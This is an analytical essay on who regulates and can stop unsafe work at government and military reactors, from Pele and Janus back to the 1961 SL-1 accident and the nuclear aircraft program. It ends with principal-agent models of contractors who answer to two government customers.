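The NRC and DOE drew opposite conclusions from the trials. The NRC thought it could regulate such facilities with few changes and at modest cost. DOE, by then under Secretary Bill Richardson, decided in 1999 that the benefits did not justify the expense and difficulty. NRC regulation would have required a change in the law, which Congress did not make.

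Part of the difficulty was deciding who should hold the licence. If the contractor held it, the NRC could demand repairs that only DOE could pay for, and the licence would have to change hands with every new contract. If DOE held it, one part of the government would be fining another. Many of the buildings also dated from the early Cold War, and bringing them up to modern standards could have been expensive.

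The government had just solved some of these problems elsewhere. In 1997 the NRC took over safety regulation of the old uranium enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth, which DOE owned and leased to a government corporation. Outside regulation was therefore possible even for old, government-owned plants. Those plants were easier to regulate because they sold fuel to power companies and had a single operator, whereas a weapons site may do dozens of different jobs, many of them secret.

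### Pele and Janus

The military is now buying reactors again, without NRC licences for its two main programs. Project Pele is a 1.5-megawatt transportable reactor. The Strategic Capabilities Office, a Defense Department office that develops prototypes, is paying for it, and BWXT is building it. DOE will authorise its operation at the Idaho National Laboratory, where it will stay as a test reactor. Homeland Security News Wire's *INL Advances Department of Defense's Project Pele Demonstration Microreactor* reported the delivery of its first fuel.

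The Army's Janus program is much larger. In August 2026 the Army chose five companies to build reactors at five bases, and it eventually expects more than 20 reactors, according to MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program*. The companies will own and operate the reactors and invest their own money. The Army will contribute up to $2.2 billion between fiscal years 2027 and 2031, but it will pay each company only for reaching agreed technical milestones, according to RTTNews' *US Army Awards $2.2 Bln To Build Nuclear Micro-reactors* (2026).

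| | Project Pele | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The Strategic Capabilities Office | The Army, at milestones, and the companies |
| Who approves the safety analysis | DOE | The Army, with technical help from DOE |
| Who can order a shutdown | DOE, by withdrawing its authorisation | The Army, by withdrawing its permit |
| Deadline | Construction due to finish in 2027 | One reactor running by September 30, 2028 |

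The entries on shutdowns are based on who grants permission to operate. The companies' own operators could also shut down a reactor, and would have to in an emergency. The Strategic Capabilities Office has whatever power to stop work its contract with BWXT gives it.

The Janus deadline comes from Executive Order 14299, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It calls for a reactor "regulated by the United States Army" to start operating at a domestic base by that date. The Army will therefore be both regulator and customer, as Naval Reactors is for the Navy. But Naval Reactors has supervised power reactors continuously since the 1950s, while the Army's power reactor program ended in the 1970s. The Army reactor that Ponangi and Lutz describe as running under its own permit today is a research reactor at White Sands, New Mexico.

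The Army does have an unusually strong power to penalise contractors. Jeff Waksman, the Army official who speaks for the program, told reporters that if a company disappoints, the Army can cancel that company's future milestones without paying a termination fee and give the money to a competitor.

The threat could also work against safety. A company that stops to investigate a suspect weld will miss its milestone just as a badly run one will, and the Army's buyers would have to tell the two apart. The Army may also have fewer alternatives as the deadline approaches. BWXT, for instance, does not expect to break ground at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, until late 2028 or to run its reactor before the early 2030s. If only one company could still meet the date, the Army would find it hard to punish that company.

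These reactors are small. Antares, another of the five companies, plans three for Fort Bragg in North Carolina, each producing at most one megawatt of electricity, about a thousandth of the output of a large commercial reactor. They also use TRISO fuel, tiny uranium particles with tough coatings that hold in radioactive material at high temperatures. An accident should therefore endanger far fewer people, though the accident at the Army's SL-1, also a small reactor, killed its whole crew.

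### Faster approvals and changing rules

DOE's own approach to reactor safety has changed since May 2025. Executive Order 14301, signed on the same day as the Army's order, directed the department to create faster procedures for test reactors and to approve at least three by July 4, 2026. In August 2025, DOE chose 11 projects for a pilot program. Ponangi and Lutz call the pace and scale unprecedented in DOE's history of authorising reactors.

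The first of them, Antares's Mark-0, achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on June 4, 2026. *Idaho's High Desert Becomes Hot Spot for Nuclear Power Revolution* (Haughey, 2026) reports that three other designs had done the same by late July. DOE said the Antares test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely" (Rigzone, *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*). That statement goes too far, because a test at essentially zero power, with no electricity generated, revealed little about how the design would withstand heat, wear and months of operation.

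DOE has also been revising the safety rules themselves. The Board's April letter lists a draft revision of the main rule protecting workers from radiation, and a memorandum from the Secretary about removing the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle from all the department's rules. Under ALARA, a site that already meets the legal dose limit must reduce its workers' exposure further where it reasonably can.

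The administration's main reason is speed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in a statement that Mark-0 showed what was possible "when American innovation is unleashed" (Antares, 2026). There is also a scientific argument against ALARA, which is based on the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. The administration called this assumption flawed in another of the May 2025 orders. If very small doses are harmless, sites are wasting money on reducing them. Scientists disagree about the effects of such doses, which are hard to measure, but many radiation protection bodies keep the assumption as a precaution.

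The Board mostly objects to how DOE is making the changes. DOE stopped using the system through which its own experts and the Board commented on draft directives, and the Board has not seen many of the drafts. The Board also pointed out that DOE was rewriting the rules while increasing production. Even people who think ALARA has outlived its usefulness can want an outsider to review its replacement.

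In May 2026 DOE also added expiry dates to several of its regulations. Expiry can force an agency to reconsider a rule that no longer makes sense. But when a safety requirement expires, the dangerous work continues without it, whereas an expired approval would require the work to stop.

### Refusing a deadline

DOE can still reject a reactor on its own site. In October 2026 it approved a safety design agreement for Mark-1, the reactor Antares hopes will generate electricity in 2027. DOE must complete further reviews before the company can run it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Antares signs BWXT TRISO fuel deal for microreactors* (2026). DOE's approval for tests in Idaho is also separate from the permission Antares will need at Fort Bragg.

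The same is true of Pele. DOE could refuse to authorise it until the safety analysis was good enough, and the Strategic Capabilities Office could not overrule that refusal. But the Energy and Defense Secretaries answer to the same President, who has given DOE its own reactor deadlines. A DOE engineer who wanted to delay Pele would need the support of a department that was trying to show how quickly it could approve reactors.

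For Janus, the refusal would have to come from within the Army. A permit office could withhold its approval, but the officials above it would also be responsible for meeting the September 2028 date. Those officials lack the protection that an eight-year term gives the director of Naval Reactors.

Neither DOE nor the Army is publicly known to have refused either program a deadline on safety grounds. Pele is late. When the Defense Department chose BWXT in 2022, it expected delivery in 2024. The delay shows that a military date can slip, but not that a safety reviewer caused it. The nearest precedents come from weapons programs. The AEC's Richard Shay held out over the Polaris missile and won, but he had his headquarters' support.

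An outside regulator may also give way. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner wanted to wait until the next refuelling, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had influenced the decision.

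The NRC's independence from the White House also has limits. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. He also ordered the NRC to speed up its review of designs that DOE or the Defense Department had already tested, and to concentrate on risks those agencies had not addressed. This saves time if the agencies' work was good, but it makes the NRC less likely to catch mistakes about hazards they examined but misjudged.

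### Would licensing take too long?

Defenders of the present system say that an outside regulator would delay reactors the military needs and would know less about them than DOE does. DOE's laboratories spent decades developing TRISO fuel, and the department has long run research reactors in Idaho and Tennessee that never had an NRC licence. Most of the 94 commercial reactors the NRC oversees are large, water-cooled and decades old, so the NRC would have to learn about the new designs from the people who developed them.

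Regulators can borrow experts, which weakens the argument about expertise. An October 2025 agreement lets NRC staff observe DOE's safety reviews and see the technical information behind them. The military can also operate under an outside licence, since the NRC already licenses a research reactor at the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute in Maryland.

The evidence on whether outside regulation causes delay is mixed. The Air Force began planning a small reactor for Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska in 2017 and chose to have the NRC license it. Janus began eight years later and may produce power first. But the Air Force was still choosing a supplier in 2025, so most of the delay had little to do with the NRC's safety review.

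Licensing would probably still add months or years to some projects, and in wartime the delay could lead to deaths. An outside regulator with narrower powers could avoid much of that delay. DOE and the Army would still approve designs, so most projects would never have to wait for the regulator's approval, but it could inspect any reactor and shut it down over a serious hazard. It would need its own engineers, members whom the President could not easily dismiss, and a right to see documents even if the agency it was inspecting objected.

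## Whether a technical office without the contract can stop unsafe work

No outside regulator inspected SL-1, a small reactor in Idaho owned by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It exploded on the night of January 3, 1961, killing the three servicemen working on it, in the first fatal accident at an American power reactor. The next day the AEC's general manager appointed a board of investigation, and a congressional committee printed the board's report as the AEC's *SL-1 Accident* (1961). Four of the board's five members worked at the AEC's headquarters or its Idaho office, so the agency was largely investigating itself.

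The important division of authority over SL-1 was inside the AEC. A headquarters office called Army Reactors was supposed to provide technical supervision, while the Idaho Operations Office held the contract. The Department of Defense had asked for the reactor in 1955, and servicemen ran it, but it belonged to the civilian AEC. The AEC never licensed it to the department or transferred it under section 91b of the Atomic Energy Act, so the department had no formal responsibility for it.

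### A reactor for the Arctic

The Army hoped that small reactors could replace the diesel fuel it shipped to radar stations around the Arctic Circle, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*. The AEC's Argonne laboratory designed the prototype, which produced 3 megawatts of heat and about 200 kilowatts of electricity. In February 1959, Combustion Engineering took over the plant under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. Its job was to gain operating experience, help develop better designs and train military crews.

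The contract required Combustion Engineering to use military personnel as much as safe operation allowed, so soldiers, sailors and airmen ran the plant around the clock. The plant superintendent, an Air Force sergeant, took his orders from the company's operations supervisor. The company's project manager had lately been spending about half his time in Connecticut.

The crew shut the reactor down for maintenance on December 23, 1960. On January 3 the day shift put 44 measuring devices into the core while Combustion Engineering staff supervised. To make room for this work, an earlier shift had disconnected the control rods, which hold back the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. The three servicemen on the evening shift had to reconnect them, and nobody from the company was there.

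Reconnecting a rod meant lifting it a few inches by hand. The training procedure set a limit of four inches but gave no reason for it. Since the reactor first started up, the central rod had been able to start a chain reaction by itself if it came out far enough. The board estimated that someone would have to raise it at least 16 inches to start the reaction, and then another six to eight inches, at about two feet per second, to cause an explosion as large as the one that occurred.

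Steam drove the water above the core against the lid so hard that the reactor vessel jumped nine feet. Two of the men died at once and the third about two hours later.

### Who could give the contractor an order

Authority over the reactor ran in a single line from the AEC's general manager through an assistant general manager to the director of the Division of Reactor Development. The line continued through the manager of the Idaho office to his Military Reactors Division, which dealt with Combustion Engineering from day to day. Army Reactors also belonged to the Division of Reactor Development but was outside this line.

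Its job description, which the general manager approved in August 1959, suggested otherwise. It said the head of Army Reactors "plans and directs" the joint program with the Department of Defense. One of his branches was to provide "central management and technical supervision" of the reactors' development, construction and operation, and to make sure all technical problems were solved.

The officials in these posts gave the Atomic Energy Commission's board a very different account of their powers. The deputy head of Army Reactors said his office had no authority to change the contract, direct operations or instruct the Idaho office. The head said he was a staff member who could observe, advise, appraise and recommend, but could not give orders to officials in subordinate offices.

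Army Reactors also answered to the Army's Chief of Engineers for the Army's reactor program, including crew training. Like Naval Reactors, it answered to two agencies, but it lacked that office's power to instruct the AEC's contractors.

Idaho's contracting officer could halt all or part of the work if Combustion Engineering broke the AEC's safety regulations or requirements, and the company could then claim neither money nor extra time. Idaho also had its own reactor engineer on the project.

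| Power | Army Reactors | Idaho Operations Office |
|---|---|---|
| To inspect | Could visit and read reports | Could visit, read reports and appraise the contractor |
| To set requirements | Could comment on procedures | Approved operating plans and procedures |
| To order a change | None | Through the contract |
| To stop work | None | If the contractor broke safety rules |
| To penalise | None | Limited, because the fee was fixed in advance |

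Army Reactors still had some influence. In early 1959 it judged that the manuals Argonne had supplied were not good enough for Combustion Engineering to use. The company had to prepare new ones, and the plant stayed shut until March while the company did this and other work. An office without the contract could evidently get results when it had a specific complaint and the contract holders did not resist.

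### Forty visits and no inspection

Between August 1958 and October 1960, military staff made about forty visits to SL-1. Most of the staff came from Army Reactors or an Army nuclear power office in Virginia, and none appears to have visited more than four times. One report, written after a visit in January 1959, described the plant as substandard in its operation, design, safety and maintenance. The other reports on file dealt with particular problems or the program's progress.

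The Idaho office's own safety visits did not cover nuclear safety. In fiscal year 1960 it reviewed the contractor's accounts, property and security, as well as its health, safety and fire precautions, but this last review did not look at how safely the crew was operating the reactor. When headquarters asked the office in 1959 whether it was monitoring the safety of its reactors, the office said it was, and headquarters did not check.

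The AEC's compliance division had inspectors who could have done this work. They were engineers with at least five years of responsible experience, and they inspected privately owned reactors. But the rules did not require the division to inspect SL-1, and nobody asked it to. The reactor had only two broad safety reviews, one by Combustion Engineering and one by a representative of Army Reactors, and both were finished by the end of March 1959.

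Each office seems to have left the next step to the other. Army Reactors staff believed that Idaho should request further independent reviews, but Idaho never requested any.

### Boron, control rods and a letter

Strips of boron on the fuel assemblies were meant to absorb surplus neutrons while the fuel was fresh. By August 1960 many strips had bowed and crumbled. Large pieces were missing, and the assemblies in the centre of the core had become extremely hard to pull out by hand. Pulling them out broke off more boron, so the operators stopped inspecting them. Combustion Engineering roughly estimated that 18 per cent of the boron was gone, but later said such estimates were unreliable.

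Losing boron makes it easier to start a reactor by accident. Engineers measure this danger by the shutdown margin, which is how far the inserted control rods hold the core below a self-sustaining chain reaction. Combustion Engineering's *SL-1 Reactor Accident on January 3, 1961* (1961) estimated that this margin had fallen from 3.4 to 2.1 per cent. In November 1960 the company added strips of cadmium, which also absorbs neutrons, and this raised the margin to 2.9 per cent.

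The company responded to the loss of boron, and its safety committee in Connecticut reviewed the problem that month. Headquarters also knew about the loss, but the reports it received did not class it as serious. Army Reactors had no regular inspections of its own to test that judgement.

Headquarters never learned that the control rods were sticking. The rods were supposed to fall into the core under their own weight when the operators shut the reactor down. By Combustion Engineering's count, they stuck in about 2.5 per cent of drops during the first 22 months and in 13 per cent during the final month. At the December 23 shutdown, two of the five rods did not drop and a third stuck after half an inch, so the crew had to drive all three in.

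The crew wrote this down in the operating log. Three days earlier, the plant superintendent had ordered every shift to run the rods through their full travel to keep them moving freely, and the company's operations supervisor gave a similar order the next day. But the project manager and another senior company manager told the board that they had not known of any significant difficulty with the rods or of the log entries. Idaho's staff knew very little about how bad the sticking was.

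The operators were not supposed to proceed with a startup if a rod took too long to drop during the tests beforehand. This rule might have stopped the reactor, but in practice they repeated the test.

The company also asked who should supervise the night shifts. It had an oral agreement with Idaho that military crews could do routine work at night without a company supervisor. On November 29, 1960, the project manager wrote to the contracting officer's representative to ask for written confirmation. He had not received an answer by the night of the accident, five weeks later.

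In this letter, Combustion Engineering was asking the AEC to confirm the arrangement. It did not think routine work needed a supervisor for safety reasons, but it was doing more experimental work at the plant and thought this was a reason to reconsider the arrangement, including its safety. In September it had proposed hiring two more people so that it could supervise every shift. According to Combustion Engineering, the AEC told it to drop the request.

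In this case, the technical office and the contract office agreed. Idaho and Army Reactors both opposed having a company supervisor on every shift, because the Army wanted to know whether servicemen could run such a plant by themselves at a remote base, and the extra supervision would have spoiled the test.

The agreement covered only routine work, so its safety depended on what people considered routine. They considered reconnecting the control rods routine because crews had done it many times before. The board thought a supervisor might have been present if they had not considered it routine.

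### The power increase that Idaho refused

Idaho could refuse a request when it saw a hazard. In the second half of 1960 it rejected a proposal to raise the reactor's power from 3 to 8.5 megawatts, because radiation during routine operation would have been too high. It accepted an increase to 4.7 megawatts.

The refusal is good evidence that Idaho could use its authority, but the acceptance is less reassuring. When the AEC's safety reviewers approved the reactor for 3 megawatts in 1958, they said that any plan for a higher power should come with a new hazards report. Idaho wanted the tests, and it was also the office that decided 4.7 megawatts was not a significant change, so it did not have to send the plan back to the reviewers.

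The reactor became unstable during the tests in November, and once it shut itself down because its power rose too high. Combustion Engineering thought the cadmium it had added to make up for the lost boron had made the reactor slightly less stable. The company then changed how it positioned the control rods, and the reactor ran steadily at 4.7 megawatts.

### Responsibility without a known cause

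The board was not certain what had caused the explosion, but thought the most likely explanation was that the central rod had risen unusually far and fast. It considered such a large accidental movement extremely unlikely unless the rod had stuck and then suddenly come free while one or more of the men were pulling hard on it. There was no direct evidence that this had happened.

The central rod also had the best record of the five, having hesitated only once in about 130 drops over the previous six months. Combustion Engineering, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion, found no evidence that any of the reactor's known problems had directly contributed to the accident. The board had no proof of a connection either, but thought the lost boron and the sticking rods might have contributed.

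The cause of the SL-1 accident was still unknown more than a year later. Tardiff (1962), an Air Force captain who had worked on the project at Army Reactors, wrote in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* that workers were dismantling the reactor building slowly so as not to miss any evidence. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath*, investigators never determined whether the rod had stuck or someone had pulled it out on purpose.

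The board was less sure what caused the explosion. Whatever the cause, it thought the core and control rods had deteriorated so much by the weeks before the accident that a prudent operator would have stopped the reactor for a thorough review.

It then apportioned responsibility, on the assumption that the central rod had stuck and come free:

- Combustion Engineering had the immediate responsibility, because it was on the site and in charge of all reactor operations.
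- The manager of the Idaho office shared the responsibility, because he administered the contract and was supposed to appraise the company's work.
- The director of the Division of Reactor Development also shared it, because he was supposed to appraise Idaho's work.

The board traced the line of responsibility up to the general manager, who had appointed the board. It absolved the military crew as a group and did not mention Army Reactors separately.

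The board also thought that the AEC's complicated chain of command might partly explain why news of the reactor's condition did not reach senior people. It found that the AEC had not clearly assigned the job of inspecting reactors for safety, and said it was "conceivable" that clearer assignments would have prevented the accident. It suspected that the company and the military crew together had been less effective than a single organisation would have been.

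### What the AEC changed

Robert Wilson, an AEC commissioner, told Congress in June 1961 that no future reactor design would let a single control rod start a chain reaction. He blamed the contractor for allowing unqualified people to make operating decisions. He also wanted independent groups to regularly appraise every reactor that the AEC owned or licensed.

The AEC asked the owners of all 47 licensed reactors about their control equipment and shutdown procedures, and tightened some of the licences. It told its own reactor managers to review their shutdown margins, and required fully qualified supervisors for both operation and maintenance. Some reactors at the Idaho site stayed shut for two years while committees reviewed their procedures. According to Idaho National Laboratory, one supervisor there recalled that two-page documents grew into thick books.

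Allan Johnson, the manager of the Idaho office, resigned in December 1961. He gave personal reasons, but people at the site wondered whether the AEC had forced him out.

Most of these changes would have made SL-1 safer however authority was divided. For example, a core that could not go critical with only one rod withdrawn would have protected the crew whether or not Army Reactors had any control over the contract.

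### Technical direction of the Air Force's missiles

The Air Force's missile program of the 1950s shows that companies will take technical direction from people who do not hold their contracts. In 1954 the Air Force set up an office in California under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever to develop Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile. The Air Force hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, a new firm of scientists and engineers, to provide systems engineering and technical direction. Convair built the missile's body, and other companies built the engines and guidance system, all under contracts with the Air Force. Ramo-Wooldridge later did the same job for Thor, the missile that Britain accepted in 1958.

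Ramo-Wooldridge could not change or cancel the other companies' contracts, but those companies had good reasons to follow its instructions. Its engineers worked alongside Schriever's officers, and the Air Force's contracting staff for the program were based with them. If a company resisted an instruction, or if following it would cost more money, the engineers could take the matter to someone who could change the contract. The companies also knew that Schriever supported the engineers and that President Eisenhower had given the program the highest priority.

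The Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missiles so that it could not steer work to itself. Its competitors still complained about how much it learned of their designs. The Air Force eventually moved much of the work to the non-profit Aerospace Corporation, whose engineers' launch letters impressed the *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board.

Army Reactors had no equivalent of Schriever. The lowest official with authority over both Army Reactors and the Idaho office was the director of the Division of Reactor Development, who was also responsible for many other reactors. Nobody at that level was watching SL-1 closely enough to notice that the two offices had different ideas about who should ask for a safety review.

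Atlas first flew successfully in December 1957 and entered service in 1959. This was fast for such a difficult machine, and it suggests that the companies acted on the technical direction they received. But it is weak evidence about safety, because a missile program can lose test missiles and still succeed as long as it learns from them. The first Atlas to fly went out of control, and the Air Force destroyed it in the air. The launch crew was at a safe distance, whereas SL-1's crew worked directly on top of the core. In 1963 and 1964, explosions during fuelling exercises destroyed four Atlas silos, though nobody died.

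Ramo-Wooldridge's instructions also mostly helped the Air Force get what it was paying for, so a contractor pleased its customer by following them. A contractor might be much slower to follow an instruction to stop work for two months over a suspect valve, and the customer might be slower to support the engineer who gave it.

### How much the division explains

Army Reactors had no reason to ask for work at SL-1 to stop, because it did not know about the sticking rods and had no report describing the loss of boron as serious. The case therefore does not show what happens when a technical office asks for unsafe work to stop and the office with the contract refuses.

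The AEC named Army Reactors the technical supervisor but gave the power to supervise to Idaho, and it did not make sure that anyone there used that power to check nuclear safety. Because duties were assigned so unclearly, the reactor kept running in a condition that the board thought should have led to a shutdown. That was a serious failure whether or not the rods and the boron had anything to do with the three deaths.

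It is much harder to show that the division of authority itself was to blame. Even within Combustion Engineering, bad news about the rods did not get from the site staff to the project manager. Idaho had much of what supporters of a single office ask for, including an engineer on the project, approval of the procedures and the power to stop work, and it still missed the problem. Outside reviewers had also missed a danger in 1958, when the AEC's hazards staff and its advisory committee on reactor safety both approved a reactor that withdrawing a single control rod could start.

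There was also no reactor with SL-1's core and a similar crew that had a single office in charge, so SL-1 has no close comparison. A single office was in charge of the Navy's reactors, but they also had different designs and much more experienced supervisors.

An inspector who read the operating log in December 1960 would have learned that the rods were sticking. An inspector from Army Reactors could have warned the Idaho office the same day, but only the Idaho office could have ordered the company to keep the reactor shut down.

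## Whether a contractor gains from having two government customers

Combustion Engineering had one contract for SL-1, so only one government office paid it. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney each had two contracts for the engines of a nuclear-powered aircraft, one with the AEC and one with the Air Force. A company with two government customers may get better terms by playing them against each other, or it may neglect what one of them wants. It may also lose years because its customers cannot agree.

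### A bomber with a reactor

The Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion program began in 1946, when the Air Force hired the aircraft company Fairchild to study whether a reactor could power a military aircraft. Such an aircraft could stay in the air much longer than one that burned ordinary fuel. When the government cancelled the program in March 1961, engines had run on nuclear heat on the ground, but no aircraft had flown on it. The program had cost about $1.04 billion. The Air Force paid $518 million, the Atomic Energy Commission $508 million and the Navy $14 million, according to GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963).

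GE's engine forced air straight through the reactor, which heated it before it passed through the turbine and out of the exhaust. Pratt & Whitney's used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the jet engine. In both cases the AEC paid for the reactor and its shielding, while the Air Force paid for the turbines and the rest of the aircraft, so each engine was split between two contracts.

Both customers wanted GE to work quickly. GE's own account, *Comprehensive Technical Report, General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962), quotes both contracts. The Air Force wanted a power plant ready for testing "at the earliest feasible date", and the AEC wanted a reactor "within the shortest practicable time".

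The AEC and the military had trouble agreeing on what the nuclear aircraft program was for. In December 1948 the AEC asked the military whether a nuclear aircraft was worth the money, and it did not get an answer until March 1951. GAO counted eight periods with different aims between 1952 and 1961, from applied research to a rush to build a bomber. In July 1959 the Pentagon told the AEC to develop only reactors with useful military performance and to put off plans for flight. The AEC's chairman complained that his agency had spent years on a reactor the military turned out not to need. The AEC did not get what it considered clear guidance until the following February.

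The companies suffered from this too. At least 14 groups reviewed the program between 1955 and 1960, usually after spending a day or two at each plant, and one of them recommended protecting the contractors from the "harassment" of constant reviews. But the Air Force or the Department of Defense had set up 13 of the 14 groups. Much of the trouble came from one customer that kept changing its mind, and would probably have occurred even without the AEC.

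### Better terms from the Air Force

GAO's review of selected parts of the program's administration dealt with cost and delay, not accidents. Its findings on the double contracts show what the companies could gain from having two customers, but not whether the contracts made any reactor test more or less dangerous.

All the main engine contracts were cost-plus-fixed-fee, and each agency based its fee on what it expected the work to cost. The Air Force's fees were much higher.

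| Contractor | Average Air Force fee | Average AEC fee |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 7.15% | 3.35% |
| Pratt & Whitney | 6.32% | 4.55% |
| Both companies | 7.04% | 3.67% |

The Air Force paid fees on about $234 million of estimated costs. At the AEC's average rate, it would have paid about $7.9 million less, a saving of under 1 per cent of the program's cost. The fees matter more as possible evidence about bargaining than for their effect on that cost.

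The Air Force had signed with both companies before the AEC did. Pratt & Whitney already had its Air Force contract when it asked the AEC for another in February 1952, and it knew the AEC would very likely have to agree, because the engine was useless without a reactor. In March, AEC headquarters told its Chicago office to negotiate. The two sides exchanged at least five drafts while they argued over fees, patents, terms for the company's staff and what would happen if the money ran out. They signed in May 1953, 14 months after the negotiations began, although the company had wanted to start work on the fuel without delay.

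GAO thought a major obstacle to agreement was the AEC's attempt to get better terms from Pratt & Whitney than the Air Force had already accepted. Pratt & Whitney did not get everything it wanted, because the AEC still paid it a lower fee than the Air Force did. The AEC saved some money but lost more than a year negotiating.

It is harder to say which agency was paying the wrong price. The Air Force replied that its fees followed the military's procurement rules and were similar to those on other comparably difficult research programs. If so, the AEC's fees may have been unusually low. A single contract would have removed the difference between the rates, but the government might have paid the higher rate on all the work.

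### Who would pay for an accident

GE held up its own AEC work for longer, over an indemnity. The company had started this work in June 1951 under a letter contract, a provisional agreement that lets work begin before the parties settle all the terms. GE wanted the AEC to promise to cover any loss or claim arising from the work, without limit, because it feared that a flying reactor might crash in an inhabited area. The AEC's negotiators pointed out that the contract did not cover flight tests and that the risks on the ground were the same as in its other reactor contracts.

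By December 1952 GE had trained staff to make fuel for critical experiments, in which engineers assemble just enough fuel to sustain a chain reaction and check their calculations against it. But GE refused to accept the fuel material. In September 1953 the AEC added a more limited indemnity, which depended on money being available. GE then began some tests in a government reactor, but still would not take enough material for the critical experiments.

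An unlimited indemnity needed the President's approval. The Attorney General advised that it should at least exclude bad faith and wilful misconduct, and the President approved it with that exception. The parties signed in July 1954, and GE started the experiments about 18 months after it was ready. The AEC called the delay unavoidable. GAO replied that taking three years to settle the matter was not timely.

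This dispute is weak evidence about the effect of having two customers, because GE could have had the same argument with one. The Air Force's money may have made it easier for GE to hold out, but that is a guess. The dispute does show that a contractor can have its own power to stop work. GE used that power to win an indemnity that protected it from claims. Because the government would now pay for most of the damage from an accident, the indemnity also removed one of GE's reasons to prevent accidents.

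### One office with two sets of contracts

The agencies did unify their technical direction. In late 1952 they put an Air Force officer in charge of both the AEC's aircraft reactor branch and the Air Force's nuclear propulsion office. In November 1957 they created a joint office, led by someone who held a post in each agency, at the AEC's headquarters in Maryland. A field office near GE's plant in Ohio handled technical management of the engines for both agencies.

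The AEC's field office continued to handle its own contracts, while the Air Materiel Command handled the Air Force's. GE therefore took engineering instructions from one office but negotiated contract terms with two. The joint office did nothing to close the gap in fees. GE's average Air Force fee was 7.14 per cent on the contract that ended in September 1958 and 7.17 per cent on the next.

Having two customers also did not guarantee close inspection. For three years, GE's monthly reports did not show what each of its main projects cost, and neither agency made GE provide better ones until fiscal year 1959. Customers who share a contractor may inspect too little even when they want the same thing, because each would like the other to do the work. However, GAO did not give this as the reason for the poor reports, and a single customer can also be careless.

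GAO proposed two remedies for future programs. The agencies could give each company a single contract, with one agency signing it and the other reimbursing its share. Better still, one agency could ask Congress for all the money and pay for everything, so that the same committees would consider the whole cost. GAO had reached similar conclusions in 1962 about the AEC and the Navy's work with Westinghouse to develop a reactor for large warships.

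The AEC accepted the single contract wherever it was "feasible and economical", and mentioned that it had already arranged one for the NERVA rocket engine. It rejected the single budget because one agency would have to defend spending that another was responsible for. This objection is reasonable, because if the AEC had paid for the turbines, it would have had to explain to Congress why the Air Force needed them.

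The Air Force also liked the idea of a single contract, but only if the agencies adopted it early. It said the joint office had considered switching in 1958 and decided against it for several reasons:

- The agency taking over would have to renegotiate contracts for work it did not understand technically.
- The engineers managing the projects would have to stop and rewrite their program documents.
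- The two agencies kept their accounts on different bases, so somebody would have to redo the financial reports.
- The agency that managed the contract would need more administrative staff.
- The AEC apparently had to be the contracting agency by law during development, but the Air Force would take over after the prototype, so the contracts would have to move twice.

These costs would have grown every year. When the agencies chose GE together in 1951, they needed to decide which of them would hold the contract, but by then the Air Force was about to sign its own.

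### Paying for speed and getting less safety

A single contract could also affect safety, because it gives one agency control of the whole fee. Economists have studied the effects of separate payments since the 1980s, calling the customers principals and the contractor their agent. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) considered several principals who separately try to influence the same agent. The principals can see the results of the agent's work but not how it worked. Each offers payments that depend on the results, and the agent considers only the total payment.

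In theory, separate customers together pay no more than necessary for whatever the agent ends up doing, but the agent may do the wrong thing. Bernheim and Whinston show that separate customers get as good a result as cooperating ones only if the cooperating ones could get the ideal work at the lowest possible cost, as if they could observe everything the agent did. If hidden behaviour already causes losses when customers cooperate, having separate customers will generally make those losses worse.

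Dangerous work rarely meets that condition. An accident can cost far more than a company can pay, or has agreed to pay, so the company may not bear the full cost of its own carelessness.

The model also puts almost no limits on how the customers split the bill, so it cannot explain why the Air Force paid twice what the AEC did. It assumes that customers make their offers at the same time, but the Air Force went first, which gave the companies terms to quote to the AEC.

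A related theory, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), explains which work a contractor with several tasks and limited time will neglect. When a customer pays more for one task, the contractor puts less effort into the others. Similarly, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests do not measure.

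Suppose one agency pays a contractor 7 for each unit of effort on the schedule, *s*, and another pays 4 for each unit of effort on safety, *t*. The contractor's cost is half the square of its total effort, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Its profit is

7*s* + 4*t* − ½(*s* + *t*)²

A unit of effort costs the same on either task but earns 3 more on the schedule than on safety, so the contractor does no safety work. It works on the schedule until another unit would cost more than the 7 it earns, which happens at *s* = 7. It then earns 49 and spends 24.5, leaving a profit of 24.5.

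The safety agency gets nothing for its money, and raising its rate from 4 to 6.9 would not change that. If it offered slightly more than 7, the contractor would stop working on the schedule and work only on safety. This all-or-nothing result is unrealistic, because some safety work also helps the schedule and most engineers would do some of it without a bonus. Still, a customer that pays less, or whose results are harder to measure, is likely to get less attention.

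Now suppose the safety agency can withhold the whole fee, including the other agency's part, unless safety effort reaches 3. The contractor will do 3 units of safety work and 4 units of schedule work, for a profit of 15.5. It would prefer the 24.5, but refusing the safety work would leave it with nothing. The safety agency gets the work without raising its rate.

If one customer could withhold only its own payments, its threat to do so would have no effect, because the contractor was not earning any of them. That customer would have to offer a bonus of more than 9 to get the same 3 units.

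The threat works only if the agency has a reasonable chance of catching a contractor that skips the safety work. The last column of the table shows how high that chance must be if a contractor that gets caught loses all its pay but still bears the cost of its work.

| Safety effort required | Schedule effort | Contractor's profit | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 24.5 | None |
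| 3 | 4 | 15.5 | About 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 6.5 | About 49% |
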